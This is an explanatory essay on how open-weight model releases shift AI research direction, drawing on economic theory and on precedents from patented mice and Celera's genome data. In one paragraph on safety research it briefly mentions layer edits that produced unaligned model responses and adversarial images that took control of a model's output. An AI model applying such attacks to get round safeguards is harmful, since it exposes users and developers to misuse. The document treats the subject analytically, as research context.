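# How openly released model weights change what problems researchers choose to work on

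## What is released, and what it means to change research direction

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run, inspect and alter the model. Developers have published the weights of many large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but have kept others private and sold access to those models instead. Supporters of open release often argue that it promotes research. That could mean that researchers do more work, study different problems, or study the same problems with a different model. This section counts only a move to different problems as a change in research direction.

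### Weights and access

A language model is a very large formula. It turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and ends with a probability for each word, or part of a word, that might come next. The weights are the multipliers. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads openly released weights gets the result of that spending for free.

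Most people use a model without handling its weights. They type into the developer's website, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the model runs on the developer's computers. Some developers also let API customers fine-tune a model, that is, train it further on a small dataset, but the customer sees little of the process and cannot change the method. The developer sets the terms and can retire a version at any time. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) point out in *The Use of Open Models in Research* that once a version is retired, nobody can replicate findings based on it.

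A researcher who has downloaded the weights can, among other things, read the intermediate numbers inside the model as it processes a sentence, rewrite a single layer, train the model further by any method, and keep the same version indefinitely. A hospital can run the model on patient records without sending them to another company. The download is free, but the computers needed to run the model cost money. Most of the open models that Miller and colleagues examined have between 7 and 70 billion parameters (roughly, weights) and probably run on one graphics processor or a small cluster. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an overview by the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk, describes it as impractical to run locally. A researcher who pays a hosting company to run such a model, and only sends it prompts,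 is in much the same position as the user of a closed model.

Releasing weights also falls short of full openness. Outsiders need the training code and training data to rebuild a model from scratch, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary*, and most developers who publish weights withhold both. None of the eight model families in Miller and colleagues' sample has public pretraining data. A researcher with only the weights may be able to find where in the model an error arises, but cannot look up which training documents led to it. Some developers also publish training checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at intervals during training, which let others see when an ability first appeared.

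Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access to a model. At the first, outsiders cannot use the model at all. The next three allow use through a single application, through an API, and through an API that allows fine-tuning. At the fifth, outsiders can download the weights. The sixth covers models released with weights, data and code under a licence that restricts their use, such as BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience. The seventh covers models released with all of these and no restrictions. "Fully open" normally refers to the top of this scale, but RedMonk (2026) applies the phrase to any model under an approved open source licence, whether or not the developer has published the data.

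### From GPT-2 to the models of late 2026

Publishing weights was ordinary practice before it became controversial. RedMonk traces the practice back to AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and OpenAI published the weights of its first GPT model in June 2018. OpenAI broke with this practice in February 2019, when it published only the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, because it was worried about misuse. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, by which time it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. In November it published the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

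OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through an API, from June 2020. The first reason it listed was that a commercial product would help pay for research. It also argued, in a passage that VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* quotes, that it could cut off harmful uses of an API and widen access gradually, but could not adjust access to a model it had already given away.

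In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them under a non-commercial licence. Within about a week someone had posted the weights online, so in practice anyone could get them. In July Meta made Llama 2 available for general download. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues judge its performance comparable to OpenAI's closed o1 on several benchmarks.

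Developers have since moved both towards and away from open release. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss, the first weights it had published since GPT-2. Meta kept its Muse Spark closed at launch in 2026. Of the 96 models that RedMonk tracks, 51 per cent are open in some form. That supply depends on commercial decisions that companies can reverse, as OpenAI and Meta have done. A developer that closes its next model still cannot recall earlier weights that other people have copied.

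The best open models are several months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of benchmark results. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months between January and May. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) put GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on its measure, six to seven months behind.

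These figures depend a good deal on the test. The 2026 analysis *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on benchmarks whose questions are public and at 8 to 10 months on private ones. It also finds that the gap was narrowest around the release of DeepSeek-R1. By Raschka's method, however, R1 was 130 days behind at launch, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released half a year earlier, was only 71 days behind. All of these comparisons leave out models that laboratories have built but not released, so the gap between the models outsiders can examine and those insiders can study is probably larger than any of these estimates.

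The best open model is often not the one a research laboratory runs on its own machine. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics processor match the best models from up to a year earlier. An academic group with a single graphics processor therefore works further behind the frontier than the headline figures indicate, though not hopelessly far.

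### More research and different research

Research direction is how a field divides its effort among problems. Total effort can grow a great deal without changing the direction. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers in a year, five of them on safety, and a developer then releases a model openly. The table shows some possible results for a later year.

| | All papers | Safety papers | Safety share |
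|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| The field doubles with the same mix | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| The field doubles and turns toward safety | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| The field doubles and every newcomer builds applications | 200 | 5 | 2.5% |

In the second row, safety work doubles without any change of direction. That is good for anyone who wants more safety results, but it isn't evidence that the release redirected anyone. In the third row, the field grows and safety's share of it also rises. The increase in safety papers equals the old share times the growth of the field, plus the change in share times the new total. This gives 0.05 × 100 + 0.05 × 200, or 5 papers from growth and 10 from the change of direction.

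In the last row, the field has moved away from safety even though no safety researcher has left the subject, because cheap access brought in new people with other interests. A study that follows individual researchers would find no change here, while one that counts papers would find a large change, and both findings would be accurate.

Researchers can also switch models while studying the same problem. Suppose five papers a year test whether chatbots refuse dangerous requests, using GPT-4 in the first year and Llama 2 in the next. The amount of safety research and its share of all research stay the same, but how far the results apply to the closed products that most people use may have changed.

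Paper counts measure research effort imperfectly. A two-page note counts as much as three years of work, and published papers give no information about organisations that do not publish, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge of their own sample.

### Four destinations of effort

AI researchers can work on capabilities, applications, interpretability or safety. Capability researchers try to make models perform better or run more cheaply. Applied researchers use models in fields such as medicine or law. Interpretability researchers explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations, and safety researchers try to prevent harm from AI systems. Many papers fit more than one category, including several that Miller and colleagues describe.

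Work on aligning a model, which means training it toward the behaviour that people prefer, can be hard to separate from work on capability. Researchers at the University of Virginia and Princeton found a simpler alignment method that takes less computation, applied it to two open models, and claimed that one of the results was the strongest model of its size at the time. Their paper uses the vocabulary of safety, but the result looks more like a gain in capability. Applications can be just as hard to classify. A group at Ohio State University fine-tuned open models on chemistry data, and one of the resulting models surpassed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. A chemist would see this as an application, though someone who builds models would see a gain in capability.

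Interpretability overlaps with safety when researchers use its methods to study a safety concern. One team altered individual layers of a model and found that even small edits to a particular layer could produce unaligned responses on subjects such as biotechnology and finance. Safety research also includes work on attacks. Another team used its knowledge of a model's internals to design images that controlled the output more than 80 per cent of the time. Defenders need to know about such a weakness, but attackers can also use the published method.

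A technique is therefore a poor guide to a study's purpose. Miller and colleagues also separate the two, recording what researchers did to a model, such as fine-tuning it, but not the aim of the research. Both the alignment paper and the chemistry paper used fine-tuning, so we can infer little from the number of fine-tuning papers about how many were on capabilities.

The choice of categories can even determine whether a field appears to have changed direction. The earlier field of 100 papers, five of them on safety, might also have ten on interpretability. If the field doubles to 200 papers, with 10 on safety and 30 on interpretability, the safety share rises from 15 to 20 per cent when interpretability counts as safety, but stays at 5 per cent when it does not. Readers need to know which rule the count followed before accepting that a release moved researchers toward safety.

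### The comparison that matters

Counting papers before and after a release is an unreliable way to measure how the release changed research. Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, a few months after ChatGPT had made language models famous. Any shift in research that year could have come from the open weights, the closed models, or the money and attention they all attracted.

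A better comparison takes the same model at the same date and varies only whether it is released openly, offered through an API, or not released. The difference between open release and no release includes everything outsiders do with the model, even work that needs only prompts. Comparing open release with API access isolates the contribution of the weights. This second comparison is the relevant one for a developer that will sell access anyway and is deciding whether to publish the weights.

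Nobody can observe one model in all three conditions at once, but some releases come close. Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale through an API on 23 October 2026. Moonshot promised at the time to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and it released them on that date. Twelve days is too short for a research project, and anyone who wanted the weights knew when to expect them.

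The interval was longer for GPT-2, whose largest version remained unpublished for about nine months while smaller ones were open. During that time, OpenAI shared the full model with four research organisations, which studied how easily generated disinformation persuades people, how extremists might misuse the model, what biases it has, and whether statistical methods can detect its output. All of these topics concern harm, but OpenAI had picked the partners while it was deciding whether the model was safe to publish, so their work does not show that restricted access turns researchers toward safety.

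The effect of a release is the difference between what researchers do with the model and what they would have done with the best substitute. If Meta had not released Llama 2, some researchers would have used Falcon or Mistral, two other open families from the same year, and some would have made do with prompting GPT-4. Bengio and colleagues describe the same reasoning about harm, using the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. When good substitutes exist, a new release may be cited hundreds of times and still barely change which problems researchers choose.

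## How the cost of access enters a researcher's choice of problem

Economists treat the choice of a research problem much like any other choice. A researcher picks the project with the highest expected reward minus cost. The reward may be money, credit among colleagues or the satisfaction of curiosity, weighted by the chance that the project succeeds. The cost includes staff, computing time, the effort of learning new methods, and access to whatever the project needs. A researcher may have to pay a fee, negotiate a licence, or spend a year building a substitute for something its owner won't share.

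After an open release, studying a model's internals takes far less money and effort, while prompting the model takes about as much as before. We would therefore expect researchers to move from prompting toward work that needs the weights. How many move depends on how close they already were to switching. A small saving can persuade those who were nearly convinced, but nobody will take up a project they don't value, even when access is free.

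### An illustrative calculation

Economists often use the logit model to turn the values of several options into the shares of people who choose them. Let *V* be a project's net value, meaning expected reward minus cost, in arbitrary units. Researchers agree on *V*, but each also has a personal liking for each project that varies at random. If these likings are independent of one another and follow a particular distribution (the type I extreme value distribution), then

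share of a project = exp(*V* of that project) ÷ sum of exp(*V*) over all projects

where exp(*V*) is the number 2.718 raised to the power *V*. One extra unit of net value therefore multiplies a project's weight in the sum by about 2.7.

The next table uses invented numbers to describe four things a researcher might do with a leading model that is closed at first and then opened. "Rebuilding" means training an imitation of the closed model for outsiders to work with.

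| Project | Net value before | Share before | Net value after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 2 | 63% | 2 | 18% |
| Studying internals | −0.5 | 5% | 2.5 | 30% |
| Fine-tuning | 0 | 9% | 3 | 50% |
| Rebuilding the closed model | 1 | 23% | −1 | 1% |

Before the release, anyone who wants to study the model's internals or fine-tune it freely faces an access cost of 3, perhaps from negotiating special terms with the developer. The release removes that cost from both projects. It also makes rebuilding the model less valuable, because an imitation is worth little once the original is free. Prompting drops from 63 to 18 per cent because those two projects have become more attractive, while prompting itself is as attractive as before.

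The release does not change the ratio of researchers studying internals to those fine-tuning, which is about six to ten both before and after. In a logit model, the ratio of two shares is exp of the difference between their net values, so a saving that is the same for both cancels out. If work on internals stands for safety and fine-tuning for capabilities, which is crude because either technique can serve either aim, then cheaper access alone multiplies both kinds of work by the same factor and cannot favour safety over capabilities in this model.

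The table also doesn't show the field growing, because its shares always add up to 100 per cent. We can allow for growth by giving each researcher the option of working on something else entirely, with a net value of 3. Out of 1,000 researchers, 368 then work on the model before the release and 666 after it. The number working on internals rises from 19 to 203 and the number on fine-tuning from 31 to 334, so the ratio between the two stays about the same.

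### When the ratio moves

This result depends on the release saving the same amount on both projects, which it often will not. Suppose the developer's API already allowed some fine-tuning, which removed two of the three units of access cost for the fine-tuning project but none for the study of internals. There would be about eight researchers on internals for every hundred on fine-tuning before the release, and about 61 afterwards. The release would then have shifted researchers toward internals, because the closed model had restricted that work more.

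Safety's share of all research can also change even if none of these ratios changes. Suppose safety accounts for half of the work on internals, a tenth of the prompting and fine-tuning, and none of the rebuilding. With the shares in the table, safety rises from 10 to 22 per cent of all work, because it relies more than other subjects on studying internals, which has become easier. The claim that easier access favours neither side is therefore true of projects that gain equally from the release, but not of whole fields that depend on weights to different degrees.

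The logit formula also implies, conveniently but often falsely, that when one project loses its appeal, the people who leave it spread over the others in proportion to the others' existing shares. The 23 per cent who were rebuilding the closed model know how to train models, so most of them would probably take up fine-tuning rather than interpretability. If so, the balance would shift toward fine-tuning even with equal savings. Economists can allow for this by letting a researcher's preferences for similar projects be correlated, but then they need to know which projects researchers regard as similar.

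Finally, a release can change a project's value as well as its cost, as it does for rebuilding in the example. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) includes both effects in a model of laboratories that gain access to AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures. A free prediction lowers the value of an experiment that would only have reproduced it, and lowers the cost of an experiment that can start from it. The balance between these effects varies by experiment. Releasing language-model weights should have similar effects, making a replication pointless and a follow-up study easy at the same time.

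### Who sets the agenda

The researchers discussed so far were free to choose their problems, but in a company a manager usually decides. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) builds a theory on that difference. In the theory, an idea earns money only if it succeeds at every one of a series of stages. At each stage a scientist can follow a practical strategy, which may carry the idea to the next stage, or an alternative that does nothing for the idea but that the scientist may find more interesting. Academics follow whichever they prefer, while a firm can insist on the practical strategy but has to pay scientists more because they dislike giving up control.

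Let *p* be the chance that practical work succeeds, Π the value of reaching the next stage, and *z* the extra pay that would compensate a scientist for doing the less appealing work. The firm does better than the university when *p* × Π is greater than *z*. Π is small near the beginning of a project and large near the end, when focus is worth paying for. Aghion and colleagues imagine a drug that will be worth $10 billion after ten successful stages. If the chance of completing the other nine is one in a thousand, success at the first stage is worth only about $10 million, and the difference between paying a scientist $100,000 a year and $200,000 matters a good deal.

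A firm that takes over a project too early can slow it down. In one numerical example, an eight-stage project has a 7.8 per cent chance of reaching the market if universities handle the first three stages, and a 4.4 per cent chance if a firm takes over after the first. The firm pays higher wages, so it hires fewer people for the early work.

In an extension of the model, the alternative strategy sometimes produces a new idea that opens up further lines of research. These lines are so far from a product that no firm would pay for them at private-sector wages, so a firm that owns the original idea keeps its scientists away from them. Academics pursue them out of interest. Aghion and colleagues therefore predict that an idea will lead to more varied research in a university than in a company, a hypothesis they leave for others to test. Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*,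 later tested a related claim about openness, using the case of genetically engineered mice.

The theory predicts that openly releasing model weights will widen the spread of topics researchers study, especially topics with no foreseeable product. While a model is closed, the people with full access are mostly employees whose managers choose the work. Since academics follow their own interests, I expect a release to benefit some interpretability research, along with many subjects unrelated to safety. However, the theory assumes academics who already have wages and work to do, while researchers who download the weights still need a salary and a graphics processor. Companies can also download the weights and direct their staff to build products with them, so a release may increase both commercial and curiosity-driven work.

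Researchers who are free to choose their problems can still end up working on much the same thing if they have similar tastes. The simplest version of the theory assumes that all scientists at a given stage prefer the same strategy, on the reasonable ground that most people find certain kinds of research more fun.

### Races and crowded problems

In the table, the share of researchers who choose fine-tuning rises from 9 to 50 per cent, yet each of them still expects a net value of 3. That cannot be right if credit for a result goes mainly to whoever gets there first. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) model a fixed number of researchers choosing among many open problems, where those who choose the same problem share its expected reward equally. Each additional researcher makes a solution more likely, but by less than the one before.

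Their simplest case has two researchers and two problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. A researcher working alone solves either problem with probability 3/8, and two working together solve it with probability 1/2. If one researcher is already working on the more valuable problem, a second who joins adds 1/8 × 3, or 0.375, to the expected value of what the pair discovers. Taking the other problem would add 3/8 × 1, which is also 0.375, so the two choices are equally good for society. But the second researcher does better by joining, because the expected reward is half of 1/2 × 3, or 0.75, compared with 0.375 for the other problem. Half of that 0.75 comes out of the first researcher's expected reward.

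When the two researchers have a second period to work in, splitting up becomes better for society (2.55 against 2.50), because a valuable problem left unsolved can still be solved in the next period. Both still choose the valuable problem first. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's general model, too many people work on "hot" problems and too few on the rest. A problem can be hot because it is valuable or because it is easy or cheap to solve. For one range of problem values, they roughly estimate that this loses up to about 20 per cent of the value of research, before counting the cost of moving people between problems. Patents do not fix this, because they reward solutions and nobody owns the unsolved problem.

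An open release makes some problems cheaper to study and therefore more popular. Crowding will then lower the reward from fine-tuning and push some researchers toward less popular work. This reduces the shift shown in the table, but the theory implies that it will not reduce it enough. Slower problems, probably including some safety problems, may still have too few researchers even when the release has made them cheaper too.

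Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find that firms can err by racing toward easy projects of lower value, or by taking on difficult inventions when they can keep a larger share of the social value. Releasing model weights should intensify the race, because many firms can start from the same weights on the same day. The effect on difficult projects is harder to predict. Cheap access helps a firm attempt them, but the firm keeps less of the value if rivals can copy the result just as cheaply.

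Bryan and Lemus also conclude that a policy can correct these errors only if it accounts for inventions that firms could have made but did not. This makes it hard to judge a release by its results, because a count of the papers that used a model leaves out the projects researchers gave up to write them.

### How far from existing knowledge

Researchers also choose how far to go beyond what is already known. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2024) models all possible questions as points on a line. The answers follow a random walk along the line, so a known answer is a better guide to nearby questions than to distant ones. A discovery is valuable partly because it helps people make decisions about neighbouring questions. A discovery too close to existing knowledge adds little, while one too far away leaves a gap in which people still cannot rely on their guesses.

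Carnehl and Schneider write *q* for the level of uncertainty above which people stop acting on a guess. The most valuable step beyond the frontier is then 3*q* long. Researchers take shorter steps, between 2*q* and 3*q*, because finding an answer takes more effort when existing knowledge gives less guidance. They also fail more often than would be best for society. Lowering the cost of research lengthens the steps and reduces the failures, but knowledge still grows in modest steps.

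A patient funder can sometimes do better by paying for a moonshot, a discovery more than 3*q* beyond the frontier. A moonshot has little immediate use, but it gives later researchers a point to work toward as they fill in the gap. This helps only when research costs are intermediate. If research were free, researchers would already take steps of the ideal length, and if it were very expensive, hardly anyone would succeed in filling the gap. *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge*, by Gans, disputes how much this supports moonshots. In its simpler version of the model, directly comparing the benefits shows that jumping ahead and then filling in the gap is never the best plan for society. The case for moonshots there is second-best, meaning that they make up for other choices that are already suboptimal.

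If an open release only makes research cheaper, this theory predicts somewhat bolder questions and fewer failed projects, with no sudden turn to distant subjects. A release might also act like a moonshot that someone else has paid for. Most outsiders could not have built the model, but once they have it, they can work on the many questions between it and what they understood before. The comparison is loose, because weights are a tool and an object of study as well as an answer, but it suggests that a surge of papers after a release could consist largely of work on these intermediate questions.

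### The streetlight effect

An ethnographer writing in The New Republic compares researchers who study what is easy to study to the man in an old joke who searches for his wallet under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he dropped it somewhere else. Khurana (2023), in *Streetlight Effects*, treats this habit as a psychological bias. But Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, use a model, a laboratory experiment and data on genetics to show that perfectly rational researchers can behave the same way.

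In their model, each project has a low, medium or high value that nobody knows until someone tries it. Everyone chooses a project, sees all the results, and then chooses again. Any number of people can work on the same project without reducing its reward. One example has five researchers and five projects. Each project is worth 0 with probability 70 per cent, 6 with probability 10 per cent and 15 with probability 20 per cent. With no information, the researchers each try a different project and then all move to the best one. Each has an expected total reward of about 14.6 over the two rounds, and the group has a 67 per cent chance of finding a project worth 15.

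Suppose everyone learns at the start that one project is worth 6. A researcher who stays with it for both rounds earns 12 for certain. One who explores alone can expect 3.6 in the first round and 7.8 in the second, for a total of 11.4. So everyone stays, each earns less than if they had known nothing, and nobody finds the best project. Exploring would have helped the other four researchers, but the explorer gets no reward for that. This outcome depends on the known project being good enough for people to choose it over exploring. If they learn that it is worth 0, they avoid it and explore the rest, and if they learn that it is worth 15, they are right to choose it.

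People behaved much like this in the experiment, in which 180 participants searched for gems hidden in mountains. Compared with revealing nothing, revealing a medium-value gem cut the share of hidden mountains that groups explored by 38.6 percentage points and their chance of finding the best gem by 56 per cent, though their earnings fell by only about 5 per cent. Revealing a low-value gem had no significant effect.

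The evidence from genetics is less tidy but closer to real research. In 1982 a study linked Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, to a gene that turned out not to be its cause, and researchers found the right gene only in 1999. Early leads on Gardner syndrome, which affects the colon, were weak; researchers searched more broadly and found the gene in 1991. Across many diseases, Hoelzemann and colleagues find that diseases with a promising but second-rate gene by 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to see a later breakthrough than diseases with only poor leads. Diseases with good early leads might differ in other ways, but the result holds when they also use the fact that genes shared with laboratory mice are cheaper to study and tend to get attention first.

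These researchers gather on a project because they know how valuable its results will be, whereas the man in the joke searches where searching is easy. An open release can create both conditions, because the model is cheap to study and its first users soon publish results that others can build on. If those results are respectable but unexciting, the theory predicts that researchers will repeat and extend them while better questions go untried. Disappointing results would do less harm, because researchers would move on to other questions. By the same reasoning, decent early results with an open model family such as Alibaba's Qwen give later researchers a reason to keep using it.

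Competition weakens the effect. When the experiment allowed at most three players to profit from a mountain, a medium-value gem reduced exploration by only about 20 percentage points, and when it allowed one, the effect disappeared. This is compatible with Hopenhayn and Squintani's theory that competition causes crowding, because the two theories make different comparisons. Sharing a reward pushes people away from a popular problem, compared with a world in which everyone collects the full amount, but it still leaves more of them there than would be best for society. Science is probably closer to full rewards for everyone. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate that follow-up projects receive about 79 per cent as many citations as the project that reached the finding first, so a researcher who joins others working on a newly released model loses fairly little by arriving late.

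## What happened when access to other research inputs changed

The theory of Aghion and colleagues predicts that easier access will spread research over more topics, but not how large the effect will be. To measure it, economists look for events that made some research inputs easier to obtain but not similar ones. They compare the change in research on the first group with the change on the second, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes lasting differences between the groups and anything that affects both equally, such as a rise in funding for the whole field. The estimate is wrong if research on the two groups would have changed by different amounts without the event.

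### Engineered mice

Biologists use mice with altered genes to study human diseases. Researchers developed three ways of making them. The knock-out method deletes a gene, the Onco method inserts one that makes the animal prone to cancer or another disease, and the Cre-lox method turns a gene off in a chosen tissue or organ. Patents covered all three, but the University of Utah never enforced its patent on knock-out mice. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit mouse repository in Maine, supplied those mice at roughly the cost of providing them. The chemical company DuPont controlled the other two patents and enforced them.

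DuPont's licence required annual progress reports on experiments, limited the sharing of mice between colleagues, and entitled the company to revenue from any commercial product resulting from the research. Few universities signed it. Murray and colleagues report that some scientists instead got Onco mice from the Jackson Laboratory, whose director had announced in 1992 that he would supply them without a licence. Others borrowed Cre-lox mice from their makers, who often wanted to be named as co-authors in return. Anyone could in principle build a new mouse, but that took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patent.

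In 1998, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated an agreement with DuPont, the *Memorandum of understanding between DuPont Pharmaceuticals Company and Public Health Service*, that let NIH scientists and the non-profit institutions it funds use Cre-lox without charge for non-commercial biomedical research. Companies still had to buy a licence from DuPont. A separate deal allowed the Jackson Laboratory to breed and distribute Cre-lox mice, as Russo reported in *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements*. A similar agreement on Onco mice followed in July 1999, and it too let DuPont earn money from commercial uses, according to the NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement* notice. The two agreements therefore gave academics easier access to the mice but changed little for companies.

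Murray and colleagues compare 28 Cre-lox and 102 Onco mice with 1,895 knock-out mice and 146 mice with natural mutations, which the agreements did not affect. Each of the 2,171 mice first appeared in a journal article between 1987 and 1998, and scientists who use a mouse normally cite its article. Citations therefore give a rough record of who used each mouse, when, and for what. In outline, the statistical model is

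expected citations to an article in a given year = exp(article effect + age effect + year effect + Ψ × after)

where "after" equals 1 for Cre-lox and Onco articles once the agreement has had time to affect publications, and 0 otherwise. The article effect allows for some mice being more popular than others. The age effect allows for the usual rise and fall of citations as an article gets older, and the year effect for changes across the whole field. Ψ measures what is left.

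Murray and colleagues estimate Ψ at 0.264 in a 2009 draft of their study, which they published in 2016. This means the opened mice received about 30 per cent more citations a year than they otherwise would have (exp(0.264) ≈ 1.30). The increase was 22 per cent in the first three years of the "after" period and 43 per cent later, whereas a backlog of postponed projects would have produced a surge that faded. Citations from 50 leading journals rose by 41 per cent, so the extra work was not mainly of marginal quality.

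### What counted as a new direction

Murray and colleagues sorted the citations to each mouse into new and old, because more citations could simply mean that the same laboratories were publishing more of the same work. An author, institution, keyword or journal was new if it had not appeared among the citations to that mouse in any earlier year. For authors, they used the last author listed on the paper, who in biology is usually the senior scientist.

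| Feature of the citing articles | Change in new ones | Change in old ones |
|---|---|---|
| Senior author | +38% | +13% (not significant) |
| Institution | +27% | +13% (weakly significant) |
| Keywords | +26% | −7.5% (not significant) |
| Journal | +38% | +20% |

Most of the growth came from people who had not used the mouse before. The figure for old authors probably includes some of these newcomers, because they count as old if they publish a second paper in a later year.

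Of the four measures, keywords come closest to measuring research direction. Across the whole sample, the articles citing a mouse in an average year carried about 75 new keywords and 55 old ones, so 57 per cent were new. Applying the two estimates to those averages gives 94 new and 51 old, or 65 per cent new, so the composition of the research changed as well as its volume. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) shows the same shift for articles published between 1992 and 1994. New keywords usually become rarer as research on a mouse settles into familiar topics. After 1999, new keywords kept declining for knock-out mice but increased for Cre-lox and Onco mice.

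"New" here means new to research with that mouse, though, so the topic may already be established in biology. Suppose a laboratory has studied kidney development in knock-out mice for ten years and then switches to a Cre-lox mouse because it has become free. The laboratory counts as a new author and adds new keywords, even though it is asking the same question. The citation data cannot distinguish it from a laboratory that takes up a question it could not have studied before. The index service also draws its keywords from the titles of the works an article cites, so a newcomer who cites different works can appear to have introduced a new topic. The data are strong evidence that each mouse's uses became more varied, but weaker evidence that biology as a whole did.

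The same problem affects the 30 per cent increase. Based on the sample's averages, the 130 opened mice together received around 1,700 citations a year, so a 30 per cent rise is about 500 citations. The knock-out mice received around 40,000 a year. If all 500 extra citations came from scientists who would otherwise have used knock-out mice, citations to knock-out mice would have fallen by only about 1 per cent. The comparison group would barely change and the estimate for the opened mice would be nearly right, even though total research had not grown.

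The two agreements also had different effects on basic and applied research. After the Cre-lox agreement, citations from basic research journals rose by 120 per cent and those from applied journals did not change. After the Onco agreement, citations from applied journals rose by 57 per cent and those from basic journals showed no significant change. Murray and colleagues attribute the difference to the restrictions each agreement removed. Scientists had found it hard to get a Cre-lox mouse at all, so the agreement helped people at the beginning of a line of research. They could already get Onco mice from the Jackson Laboratory, but DuPont's claim on any eventual product had discouraged work close to clinical use. This suggests that whether wider access shifts research toward basic or applied work depends on which restriction is lifted. However, the Cre-lox figure comes from only 28 mice,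 and the classification counts every multidisciplinary journal as basic.

The main threat to all these estimates is that NIH might have pressed hardest for Cre-lox and Onco mice just as demand for them was about to rise sharply. Murray and colleagues reply that scientists had lobbied throughout the 1990s and that the agreements could have come in almost any year. Before the agreements, the citation trend for the two kinds of mice was statistically indistinguishable from the trend for knock-out mice. But so few mice were affected that the year-by-year estimates are imprecise, and a small difference in trend could have gone undetected.

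### The supply of new mice

Free access could also have a cost. If the makers of a research tool earn less from it, they may make fewer tools. The 2009 draft sets out both sides of this in a simple model with two stages of research. Let *p* be the chance of success at each stage, *V* the value of the final product and *w* a researcher's wage. Openness transfers an amount ψ from the first stage to the second, because later researchers no longer have to share as much of their return. It also raises *A*, the chance that a successful first stage finds anyone willing to take it further. The first stage is then worth

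*p* × *A* × (*pV* − ψ − *w*) − *w*

With *p* = 0.5, *V* = 100 and *w* = 5, the first stage is worth 6.25 when there is no openness (ψ = 0) and an even chance of finding a follower (*A* = 0.5). If openness transfers 10 to the second stage and *A* stays the same, the first stage is worth 3.75, and fewer people will attempt it. If *A* also rises to 0.8, the first stage is worth 9. In this example, the early researcher gains from openness whenever *A* rises above about 0.64.

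In the published article, Murray and colleagues report that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. The American Economic Association notes that a more basic theory of intellectual property might have predicted a decrease.

This is reassuring about the scientists who create new strains. They publish the strains in journals and gain credit when colleagues use them, so wider use is part of their reward. The evidence reveals little about companies like DuPont, which had developed Cre-lox years earlier and kept its commercial rights. Nobody can learn from the mice whether a company would have developed the method if it had expected to give academics free use. The scientists who made new strains are more like the people who publish fine-tuned versions of a released AI model than like the company that trained the original.

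### Celera's genes and gene patents

The findings of two studies of human genes seem to conflict on whether restrictions matter. The earlier study is about Celera, a company that raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence the human genome. The public project posted each sequence online within 24 hours. Celera disclosed its draft in 2001 and stopped there. For genes that the public project had not yet sequenced, Celera required users of its data to accept a contract that banned redistribution and commercial use without a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, and universities between $7,500 and $15,000 for each laboratory. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it too, in 2002 or 2003, and everyone knew in advance that they would.

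*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) compares 1,682 Celera genes with 2,851 others that became public in 2001. By 2009, researchers had published an average of 1.2 papers per Celera gene linking it to a human trait or disease, compared with 2.1 per gene for the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3 per cent of Celera genes and 5.4 per cent of the others.

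Part of this gap predates Celera's contracts. The public project had targeted genes of known medical importance first, so the genes left to Celera were less promising on average. When Williams controls for publications on each gene up to 2000, the shortfall in papers shrinks from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene. She therefore adds two comparisons that avoid comparing Celera's genes with more promising ones. The first follows the same genes over time. Publications jumped in the first year after the restrictions ended and stayed higher. The second compares 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with 635 that became public in 2003. Earlier publications do not predict which genes had to wait the extra year, so the delay was close to random.

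The genes released later soon attracted as many new papers a year as the others, but knowledge about them did not catch up. They remained less likely to have a known link to a trait, and the data are consistent with a permanent loss of one year of research. Williams estimates that research and product development fell by 20 to 30 per cent overall.

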